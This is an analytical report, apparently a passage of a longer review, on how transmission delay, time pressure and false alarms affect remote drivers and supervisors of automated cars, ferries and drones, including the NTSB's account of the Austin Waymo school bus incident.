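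Lim and colleagues put the start of the decline between 300 and 400 milliseconds, although 500 was the first delay at which the error differed significantly from the error without delay. Their timings suggest that driving suffered at shorter delays too. Drivers took 13 per cent longer over the course at 100 milliseconds than at 0, and 22 per cent longer at 300, so they probably held their path partly by slowing down. At 900 milliseconds they finished in 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 without delay. Lim and colleagues interpret this as drivers giving up and heading for the finish once they could no longer control the car. Some of these cars hit few cones because they had left the track, so the number of cones hit is a poor measure of safety at long delays.

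In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also measured brain activity as ten people steered a simulated robot with a joystick, with their commands delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds. After accounting for differences between individuals, the researchers found that delay explained 67 per cent of the remaining variation in speed and 81 per cent of that in path error. When they compared each delay with the next, the first significant loss of speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

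The brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Theta and beta activity rose at the front of the head and alpha activity fell further back, a pattern that earlier research associates with a heavier mental load. The recordings did not differ significantly between delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues infer that people had reached the limit of their mental resources, and suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay. But a non-significant difference among ten people is weak evidence of such a limit. The suggested maximum is also odd because speed and accuracy had already suffered at 300 milliseconds.

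Trautmannsheimer and colleagues studied longer delays with 25 people in a simulator. Their equipment already took 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering movement, and they added either 100 or 300 more, for totals of roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds. Both are well above Neumeier's limit. At the longer delay, drivers reversed steering direction more often, as one would expect if delay makes them overshoot and correct. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55 times.

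With 300 milliseconds added and a reasonably sharp picture, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. This is limited reassurance, because the best condition already included the 413 milliseconds and a similar speed doesn't show that the driving was equally safe. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues regard the drivers' heart activity as their most sensitive measure, but their table shows both heart rate and the time between beats increasing with delay. One should fall when the other rises, so this part of the study deserves little weight until they explain the contradiction.

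### Is there a threshold?

Published limits on delay vary widely. Lim and colleagues cite work in which performance deteriorated seriously from 170 milliseconds when people drove fast, while the 2019 study took a maximum of 700 milliseconds from earlier research by Davis and colleagues. Part of the disagreement is statistical. A small effect becomes significant only with enough participants, so the shortest delay that has a significant effect depends on the size of the study as well as on human ability. It also depends on what the study measures. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, brain activity changed at shorter delays than speed or path error did.

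The 2019 medians do not suggest that delays below 300 milliseconds are safe. In the slalom, variation in lane position rose by 0.20 metres over the first 300 milliseconds of delay and by 0.14 metres over the next 300. On the bends, most of the increase came over the second 300. Three delays are too few to show the shape of the curve between them, but a threshold at 300 milliseconds would have produced the opposite pattern in the slalom.

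Control theory predicts a sharp limit for a driver who keeps the same speed and corrects in the same way, and the lane-keeping program came close to showing one. But people adapt by slowing down and working harder as the delay grows, and their driving breaks down only when they can't or won't slow down enough. A gradual decline followed by a breakdown fits both the theory and the experiments, and the delay at which this breakdown occurs depends on speed and the difficulty of the course.

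A speed limit that depends on the delay therefore makes more sense than one maximum delay for every situation. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test with a real vehicle in which the lag from the network and the steering system was usually low but could reach 750 milliseconds. The researchers judged the system safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which the vehicle travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds. Neumeier's thesis includes an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as network delay rises, based also on braking distance, curves and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Such an algorithm helps only if traffic allows the car to slow down, and a very slow car is a hazard on a fast road.

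### Variable delay and practice

A driver can learn to begin each turn early by the same amount if the delay is constant, but she can't know how early to begin if it changes from moment to moment. Most researchers therefore expect variable delay to be worse. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* cites earlier work in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of variability from the effect of size, because a small delay is easier to handle than a large one whether or not it varies.

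The 2019 study did not confirm the expectation. On a longer course, the round-trip delay changed from section to section, up to 500 milliseconds. Variation in lane position was 1.59 metres, significantly greater than on the bends with no delay but not significantly greater than on the bends with constant delay. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the median speed on the long course was 53 km/h, far higher than on the bends, and everyone had already practised on that course without delay. The delay also stayed the same within each section, whereas on a mobile network it can change with every message.

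Drivers disliked the changes in delay. Seventeen of the 28 complained of unpredictable delays on the long course, but nine of them made the same complaint after driving with a constant delay of 600 milliseconds. People evidently find it hard to tell a varying delay from a long one, perhaps because the effect of a constant delay changes with the vehicle's speed and the bend in the road.

Engineers can make a variable delay constant by holding faster messages until they are as late as the slowest ones. If most messages take 100 milliseconds and a few take 300, the driver then has a constant delay of 300 milliseconds. The delay is predictable, but it reduces phase margin all the time instead of occasionally. None of these experiments tested whether the predictability outweighs the lost phase margin.

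Years of ordinary driving seem to help only while the car is still controllable. In Lim and colleagues' study, without delay, the four people who had driven for more than ten years had about a third less path error than the ten least experienced. At 900 milliseconds, both groups did almost equally badly. Practice with the delay may matter more. In the 2022 corner test, average path error fell from 0.34 metres on the first remote lap to 0.24 on the second, compared with 0.17 for a driver in the vehicle. The gap between remote and in-vehicle driving thus shrank by over half, though the operator could anticipate the corner by the second lap.

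Anticipation doesn't help with a gust of wind or a child running into the road, because the driver can't start correcting before she knows about the problem. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of a remote driver's performance, and recommends targeted training. The total includes human errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how many were due to delay. None of the simulator studies trained people for weeks, as an operating company would, so the value of long practice is still unknown.

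### Showing the driver the present

A predictive display compensates for the delayed view by estimating where the vehicle is now, or where it will be when the next command arrives. The control station calculates the vehicle's movement from its last reported position and speed and the recorded commands whose effects are not yet visible. The display draws a "ghost" vehicle at the predicted position, or shifts the camera picture to match. At 10 km/h with a 0.5-second round trip, the ghost would be about 1.4 metres ahead of the position in the last picture. The ghost responds as soon as the driver turns the wheel, so if the prediction is accurate, she can see the effect of her steering without delay.

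In *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation*, a predictive display reduced path error in the corner test from 0.34 to 0.23 metres on the first lap and from 0.24 to 0.19 metres on the second. On each lap, it removed about two-thirds of the difference between remote driving and driving from inside the vehicle. These were single laps at 10 km/h, so the exact proportion means little. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) reports a better result from a simulation with a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds. With either of two predictive displays, the car followed the same path between closely spaced obstacles as it did with no delay.

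Prediction is easier in simulation, because the simulated car is likely to behave much as the predictor's model expects. On real roads, predictive displays are least reliable in the conditions that make a car hardest to control. According to *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023), a predictor that relies on a model of the vehicle becomes inaccurate on a slippery road or in a crosswind. A predictor that extrapolates from incoming data without such a model needs time to converge, so its predictions are late. Combining the two brings only a small improvement. When the prediction is wrong or late, the driver can steer the ghost accurately while the real vehicle goes somewhere else. Uncertainty about how the vehicle will respond also adds to the driver's workload, according to *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for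 Delays* (2022).

Even a better vehicle model can't predict what other people will do, because the predictor works only from the driver's commands. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb after the camera takes its last picture, that picture doesn't show her in the road, and moving the viewpoint forward won't put her there. Good results on empty courses are therefore weak evidence of how well the predictor will work in traffic.

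In the 2022 framework for trajectory guidance, the driver still uses a wheel and pedals, but the system infers her intended path from these inputs and the vehicle follows it by itself. The vehicle makes the rapid corrections on board, with almost no delay. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) adds the driver's eye movements to the prediction. In simulations with people at the wheel, this version made the vehicle easier to manoeuvre and reduced mental load when the delay exceeded 200 milliseconds. It also performed better than the version without eye tracking at almost every delay. On-board path following can prevent the weaving, but the driver still chooses the path from a delayed image. If a cyclist has since moved into the path, the vehicle has to detect the cyclist with its own sensors and brake.

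## How does delay affect a supervisor who is not steering?

When a supervisor advises a vehicle, or watches it and occasionally takes over, delay harms her decisions because she judges an out-of-date picture and can do nothing about a hazard while a message is travelling. Either problem can occur without the other. She may have ten minutes to spare and still give bad advice because the picture is old, or see an almost current picture and still answer too late. Delay doesn't make her weave, because she isn't making constant steering corrections.

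### Judging an outdated picture

An old picture does harm only if the scene has changed since the camera recorded it. If a fallen tree blocks the road, a picture a minute old is as good as a live one, but a picture one second old may be useless for judging whether a gap in traffic is wide enough.

Suppose that something important in a scene changes at random, on average once every 20 seconds. The probability that it changes within t seconds is then

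1 − e^(−t/20).

With a delay of 0.15 seconds in each direction, the scene has 0.3 seconds to change, and the probability that it does is 1.5 per cent. If the assistant also thinks for 7 seconds without looking at the screen again, the probability rises to 31 per cent. Most of the risk then comes from the time she spends thinking, so a faster link would barely reduce it. She can reduce it by checking the live video just before she answers. The operator of an underwater vehicle often can't do this, because the next report may be a minute away.

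A remote driver notices lag when she turns the wheel and the vehicle doesn't seem to respond. A supervisor who only watches may not notice it, because video that arrives two seconds late can look as smooth as live video. If she knew about the delay, she could roughly allow for it (a boat moving at 5 knots covers about 5 metres in two seconds). McNamara writes that Waymo instructs its operators to escalate a case when latency is significant. They can do so only if their screens display the delay or it is long enough to be obvious.

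### Running out of time

Subtracting each step of the supervisor's response from the available time gives her margin:

time to spare = available time − delay to the operator − noticing − understanding − acting − delay back.

Any wait for a free operator also reduces the time left to act. The table shows the calculation for three invented cases: a robotaxi stopped across a junction with a truck approaching, a ferry in the path of a boat, and an underwater vehicle drifting towards a fishing net. In the ferry case, the boat is 20 seconds away and the ferry needs 6 seconds to get clear, so its operator has 14 seconds.

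| Seconds | Robotaxi | Ferry | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 8 | 14 | 300 |
| Delay to the operator | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Noticing | 1 | 4 | 60 |
| Understanding | 3 | 5 | 90 |
| Acting | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Delay back | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Time to spare | 2.6 | 2.6 | 40 |

Doubling both delays would still leave the robotaxi and the ferry 2.2 seconds to spare, but the command to the underwater vehicle would arrive 40 seconds too late. Doubling the time the supervisor takes to understand the situation would make all three responses late. For a vehicle on a fast link, a clearer display may therefore help more than a faster network.

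Some hazards leave a remote person no time to act. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining the case.

### Twenty seconds or sixty

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experimental evidence on supervisors who have little time to act. Remote supervisors of a simulated ferry had either 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision. The ferry was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre autonomous passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Half of the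 32 participants were licensed navigators and the other half regularly played video games.

The ferry crossed the canal at 3 knots with nobody steering. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat travelling at about 5 knots. The ferry's software could not deal with two boats at once. To avoid a collision, the supervisor had to press a button to take control and then move the ferry away with a joystick. The researchers set how much time the supervisor had by changing where the second boat started, which works out to about 50 metres away for 20 seconds and 150 metres for 60 seconds.

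Some supervisors got a warning on the screen, and others had to notice the danger unaided. The simple task was to watch one ferry among fewer than ten boats, and the complex task was to watch three ferries among fifteen boats. The danger arose after they had watched for either 5 or 30 minutes. The following shares of supervisors took over too late.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, simple task | 0% | 25% |
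| 20 seconds, complex task | 25% | 100% |
| 60 seconds, either task | 0% | 0% |

Everyone who had 60 seconds took over in time. When supervisors had only 20 seconds, the outcome depended on the other conditions, and those who supervised three ferries and got no warning were always too late. This fits the time budget, since a warning reduces the time needed to notice a problem and a simpler scene reduces the time needed to understand it.

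Taking over in time was not always enough. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if, when the supervisor took control, both boats were still farther from the ferry than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. The second boat covered that distance in 6 seconds, so a supervisor with 20 seconds had to take over within about 14. The researchers combined their results in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with a table of probabilities for each. Averaged over the other conditions, it gives these probabilities:

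| | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Too late | 0.375 | 0 |
| In time, but too close | 0.430 | 0.312 |
| Adequate | 0.195 | 0.688 |

The probability of an adequate takeover was thus about 0.20 with 20 seconds and 0.69 with 60 seconds. With 60 seconds, nearly a third of takeovers came when a boat was already too close. Three more sessions ended in a collision after the supervisor had taken control.

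### How far to trust the ferry figures

The shares in the first table are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests four sessions in each combination of time, task and warning. With four sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of lateness is 0 to 60 per cent if none was late and 40 to 100 per cent if all were. The best and worst conditions at 20 seconds might therefore differ much less than they appear to.

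The overall comparison between 20 and 60 seconds is more reliable. If there were four sessions in each combination, 6 of 16 supervisors were late with 20 seconds and none of 16 with 60. If the available time made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 2 times in 100. However, Cheng and colleagues also mention ten sessions in which the boats collided before anyone took over, and they do not reconcile this with the six that the table implies. If ten is correct and all ten had 20 seconds, 63 per cent of supervisors were late at 20 seconds, not 38.

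The figure of 0.195 is the product of 0.625, the share of supervisors who took over in time, and 0.3125, the network's probability that the boats were far enough away. Multiplying them assumes that, for a given available time, taking over in time and being far enough away are independent, but a supervisor who takes over later is also closer to the boat. If 0.3125 means 5 of all 16 sessions with 20 seconds available, those five supervisors must also have taken over in time, and the share of adequate takeovers was 0.31. The difference in that share between 20 and 60 seconds would then be smaller, though still large.

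Navigators and gamers took over about equally quickly. Groups of 16 are too small to rule out a moderate advantage for navigators, and steering a canal ferry with a joystick may be more familiar to gamers. The length of the watch beforehand also made no significant difference to how quickly people took over, although Cheng and colleagues found that it affected how close the boats were by the time they did.

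Cheng and colleagues varied the available time rather than the transmission delay, so the effect of delay can only be inferred from their results. A supervisor with 20 seconds available would have 18 left after a total delay of 2 seconds. If the probability of an adequate takeover rose linearly between 20 and 60 seconds, each second lost would lower it by 1.2 percentage points. A round-trip delay of 0.4 seconds would then lower it by about half a point, and a delay of 2 seconds by about two and a half points.

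The experiment tested only two available times, so it cannot show whether failures rise linearly as time shrinks, and they probably don't. If most people need between 12 and 18 seconds, losing 2 seconds matters a great deal to someone who has 16 and hardly at all to someone who has 50. A slow link would also give supervisors an outdated picture and make the ferry harder to steer once they took over, but the experiment tested neither effect. It does support the view that supervisors fail when they have too little time, which a long enough delay would cause.

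### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented case of wrong advice from a remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The facts come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026, investigation HWY26FH007).

A school bus stopped on a four-lane street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo car. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind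 it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB has established that the agent gave wrong information and that the car then drove on. Its account does not mention delay or give the age of the agent's picture, what the picture showed or how long the agent took to answer. The investigators have not stated a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

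The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey goes further than the NTSB by asking in its report whether the agent held an American driving licence, whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice. The question about delay is legitimate, but the report does not answer it.

Delay is also an unlikely explanation for the agent's answer. The Waymo car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the agent its question, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A picture a few seconds old should have shown the same signals as a current one. Delay could have misled the agent only if the picture dated from before the bus put out its stop arms, which would require a delay far longer than Waymo's usual fraction of a second. A frozen or blurred picture, a passing car that blocked the view, a misreading of the question or a simple mistake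 could explain the answer better.

The agent was not short of time either, because the car was stationary and could have waited until the bus left. According to McNamara's letter, Waymo measures agents' performance by correctness and handling time, so an agent may feel rushed even when the car can wait, but nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that this agent felt rushed.

Investigators could settle the matter with the video the agent saw and the times of the question and the answer. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, asked Waymo for such records about earlier incidents with school buses. It also asked what part remote assistants play and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. NHTSA sent the request on 3 December 2025, nearly six weeks before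 the Austin case.

### Does the vehicle reject bad advice?

The companies' assurance that their software rejects dangerous advice is most convincing when something is in the car's way. According to Wempe, Motional's software checks the car's surroundings when it carries out the advice and does not proceed if an object is in the planned path. McNamara describes a Waymo car that detected a cyclist about to enter its suggested route and waited until the road was clear before taking it. Outdated advice does little harm in such cases because the car's sensors can detect what has changed.

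In Austin the road ahead was apparently clear, but the advice was unsafe because of what the lights and stop arms meant. The car had requested help with that question. If it did so because its software had low confidence in its own interpretation, the software was poorly placed to overrule the answer. The companies' letters repeatedly describe the vehicle as an independent check on the person, but in this case the vehicle was relying on the person to check its interpretation.

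Waymo's software had also misjudged stopped school buses without any human advice. In a filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

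That fault may not have caused the January case, in which the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. But software that has driven past school buses without being told to is a weak safeguard when a person wrongly tells it that the signals are off.

Outsiders still cannot tell how many of Waymo's school bus incidents involved a remote assistant, because NHTSA has not yet identified the causes (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). In November, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo says it has considerably improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The NTSB is also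 investigating a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

The companies' assurance is thus credible for advice that conflicts with what the sensors clearly detect, but much weaker for advice about what a scene means. None of the published letters gives the number of times the software has rejected advice or the number of times it has accepted wrong advice. Without both figures, nobody can estimate how well the check works.

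One improvement would be to require a second agent to confirm a "no" before the car moves. A wrong "yes" in Austin would have made the car wait briefly, while the wrong "no" sent it past children who were boarding a bus. Confirmation would lengthen the response, but a stationary car can usually wait.

### Time stamps and expiry

The vehicle can attach a time stamp to each picture, recording when the camera took it. The control centre can then subtract that time from the current time and display the picture's age, so the supervisor knows how far to trust it.

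The age is only as accurate as the two clocks. If the vehicle's clock is half a second fast, a picture that is half a second old appears new. Satellite signals keep the clocks of cars and ships accurate enough. An underwater vehicle can't receive those signals while submerged, but its clock is unlikely to drift by more than a second or so in a day, which is small compared with an acoustic delay of many seconds.

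A more serious mistake is to timestamp the message at the wrong point. If the software adds the time just before transmission, the message's calculated age omits the delay from the camera and the video coding. If a camera freezes and the software keeps stamping the same image with the current time, the picture looks current however old it is. A position report can mislead in the same way if it shows when it was sent, but the vehicle measured the position a minute earlier.

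Time stamps also let a vehicle discard commands that arrive too late, as May Mobility's vehicles do. The designer has to choose the time limit. A shorter limit screens out more outdated advice, but it also discards good advice whenever the network slows down, so the vehicle has to ask again and wait longer.

The effect of an age limit on commands also depends on when the vehicle starts counting. Suppose a vehicle discards commands more than 1 second old, and an assistant studies a still picture for 8 seconds before she answers. If the vehicle measures age from the moment she presses the button, her command is a fraction of a second old when it arrives, so the vehicle accepts it even though the picture she used is more than 8 seconds old. A stricter design attaches the picture's time stamp to the command, so that the vehicle measures the picture's age instead. The limit would then have to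 allow for normal thinking time.

Some commands are still worth obeying when they arrive late. An instruction to proceed becomes more dangerous with age, but an order to abort a mission is often still useful a minute later, and an underwater vehicle that discarded it could be lost. Time limits also don't stop wrong answers that arrive promptly. They would not have stopped the answer in Austin if it was based on a current picture and reached the car at once.

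### Stopping and waiting

A safe stop, or minimal risk condition, is the most powerful of these safeguards because it can give the assistant more time. If a robotaxi is parked safely at the kerb, the assistant may have ten minutes instead of ten seconds, and a delay of half a second no longer matters. The vehicle also doesn't need a working link to make the stop. Wempe says that if Motional's assistants can't solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send staff to it.

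The vehicle must recognise that it needs to stop, then stay stopped until it is safe to go on. In Austin the car stopped but then drove on because of bad advice. A vehicle may also be unable to reach a safe place, for instance if its sensors have failed or the shoulder is blocked.

A stop that is safe for the vehicle can also endanger other people. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a stationary Waymo car got in the way of an ambulance after a shooting in Austin. A police officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and according to the police there were no serious consequences. But when a patient is losing blood, every second that the officer and the remote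 staff need to move the car reduces the time left for treatment.

On water, a vessel that stops can still drift or lie in another vessel's path. In Cheng and colleagues' scenario, the ferry stopped automatically for the first boat, which put it in the way of the second. Underwater vehicles commonly float to the surface when a mission fails, where they can regain radio contact. That works in open water, but a vehicle under ice can't surface, and one beneath a shipping lane may come up in front of a ship.

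## Why are so many alarms false, and what do they do to the operator?

When real problems are rare, most alarms are false, even if the equipment is good. A vehicle passes through so many uneventful moments that a small chance of error in each produces more false alarms than real problems. Operators learn from experience how reliable the alarms are, and may then respond late, or not at all, to a real one.

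### Rare problems and the alarm threshold

An alarm system takes a reading, such as the temperature of a thruster, and sounds when the reading passes a threshold. Readings vary, so a healthy thruster occasionally reads too hot and a failing one occasionally reads normal. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of real problems that set off an alarm) and the false alarm rate. To raise the hit rate without more false alarms, engineers need a better sensor or better software, and there are limits to both. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, considered perfect detection hard to achieve in practice even with reliable, low-cost radars.

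Suppose that something is wrong on 1 occasion in 1,000, and that the alarm has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over 100,000 occasions there are 100 real problems, and 95 of them set off the alarm. The other 99,900 occasions produce 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are true. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates. If p is the probability that something is wrong on a given occasion,

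share of alarms that are true = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)).

If something were wrong on half of all occasions, 99 per cent of the same system's alarms would be true. Schuler (2024) points out in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that researchers usually make hazards far more common in the laboratory than they are in reality, which makes their results harder to apply to real operation.

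In the standard model of signal detection theory, the readings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for occasions without a problem and one for occasions with a real problem. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′. The larger it is, the better the system can distinguish the two. In this example d′ is about 4. The table shows how the same system's results over the same 100,000 occasions change as the designer moves the threshold.

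| False alarm rate | Problems detected | Problems missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

Among these settings, most alarms are true only when the system misses at least a fifth of the problems.

Some working systems do much worse than the example. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of alerts in West African upper airspace, each warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. Expert reviewers judged 313 of the 315 alerts false. The causes were partly technical, so the rarity of real conflicts doesn't fully explain the false alerts, and repairs might reduce them.

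An alarm can also be needless when the equipment is working as designed. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, reserve "false alarm" for a random activation that the driver can't interpret. They call an alarm unnecessary if the software classified the situation as hazardous but the driver doesn't consider it so. For example, a warning about a pedestrian who has already stopped at the kerb is unnecessary, but the driver can see the reason for it. A remote supervisor may find the two kinds harder to tell apart because she sees only what the cameras and display show. Both count as false alarms here because neither needs her attention.

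### Errors per operator-hour

An error rate per message says little about a working day until it is converted into errors per hour. If a vehicle reports every 10 seconds and 1 message in 1,000 is wrong, it sends

360 × 0.001 = 0.36 wrong messages an hour,

or one in a little under three hours. Someone who supervises 30 such vehicles receives about 11 an hour, one every five and a half minutes. If each takes half a minute to check, they use up 9 per cent of her time.

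This error rate is also Thieme and Utne's threshold for a high rate. At that rate, the operator of a single underwater vehicle that reports once a minute would see one wrong message about every 17 hours. Limiting errors per operator-hour would treat the two jobs more consistently than limiting errors per message.

The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. A loose connector may produce 200 wrong messages in a row and then none for a month. An operator can recognise a persistent fault like this and mute its messages, but would have to check 200 unrelated errors one by one.

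### Two ways of depending on an alarm

In 2001 the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when the alarm is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, making people slower to respond, because a smaller share of alarms are true. Misses should reduce reliance, making people keep checking the instruments at the expense of their other work, because silence is less often safe.

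In the example with 1 problem in 1,000, about ten out of eleven alarms are false, and a problem goes undetected in only about one of every 20,000 occasions when the system stays silent. The operator therefore has good reason to rely on the system's silence and little reason to hurry when an alarm sounds, except that ignoring the one true alarm in eleven could be disastrous.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) tested the prediction in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each person guided a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures, which an automated aid was supposed to announce. By Schuler's account, one experiment compared no aid, a perfect aid and two aids with 67 per cent reliability, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The results fitted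 Meyer's distinction. With the unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

### Where the pilots looked

A similar simulation with eye tracking shows more about how an aid's errors affect pilots. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that made four errors over ten system failures, which the researchers called 60 per cent reliability. One of these imperfect aids gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect. The first three rows of the table cover failures that occurred while the pilot was busy inspecting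 a target.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of quiet time spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Busy pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms detected fewer than half of the failures, although the aid signalled nearly all of them. Pilots with no aid detected 92 per cent. After an alarm, the false-alarm group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges and then about 7 seconds longer to respond than the group with a perfect aid, presumably because they were checking whether the alarm was true. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges within 4 seconds of an alarm. They complied fully with the alarms, but between alarms they spent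 more of their time watching the gauges than pilots with no aid did.

None of this happened when pilots had time to spare. Every group then detected every failure, and all three aids, even the unreliable ones, cut the response time from about 7 seconds to between 2 and 3.5. The pilots also put their main task first, and their navigation hardly suffered under any condition. False alarms did harm when people had something more important to do, so they are a bigger danger to someone supervising 30 vehicles than to someone supervising one.

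The figures are rough. The statistical tests imply only seven or eight pilots in each group, and each pilot experienced only ten failures, some in busy periods and some in quiet ones. The two averages in the no-aid column must also cover different sets of failures, because the pilots can't have responded after 11.5 seconds to gauges they first looked at after 19 seconds.

### False alarms can damage reliance too

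The eye-tracking results didn't fully fit the two-part theory. Pilots whose aid rarely missed a failure had little reason to watch the gauges while it was silent, but they watched them almost as much as pilots with no aid. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* and published it in a journal the following year.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that required some mental arithmetic. They did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group worked without an aid, and the other three each had an aid to announce these failures. The first aid was perfect. The second announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the third gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore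 right in 60 per cent of trials.

Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect aid. This delay is the expected loss of compliance. But the false-alarm group also did worse at joystick tracking before any alarm sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 98 for the group with a perfect aid and 131 for the group with no aid. They were evidently watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, although they knew that their aid never missed a failure.

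Misses impaired performance in fewer ways than false alarms did. Students with the miss-prone aid also tracked poorly, with an average error of 182, but they responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid. Over all trials, sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss because the operator discovers it at once and is annoyed by it, whereas she may learn of a miss much later or never. People may then conclude that the aid is generally poor, without considering which kind of error it makes. Another possible explanation, which the experiment can't distinguish from the first, is that the group heard more alarms, each of which pulled their attention from the joystick.

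The experiment's conditions were also extreme. Each imperfect aid made only one of the two kinds of error, while real systems make both. The false-alarm aid sounded on 80 per cent of trials without a failure, a rate few engineers would tolerate. But because real failures were so common, only 44 per cent of its alarms were false. Operators experience the share of alarms that are true, and that share was higher in the experiment than in many control rooms.

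### Is an unreliable alarm worse than none?

The rule of thumb that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. According to Schuler, they took 35 data points from 20 earlier studies and fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to how much it helped or hurt. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70. Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variance, so other differences between the studies mattered more.

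*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, by Wickens and Colcombe, cites evidence that people may continue to depend on an aid that falls below the line, even when they would do better to ignore it. A bad alarm system can therefore do harm through too much trust as well as too little.

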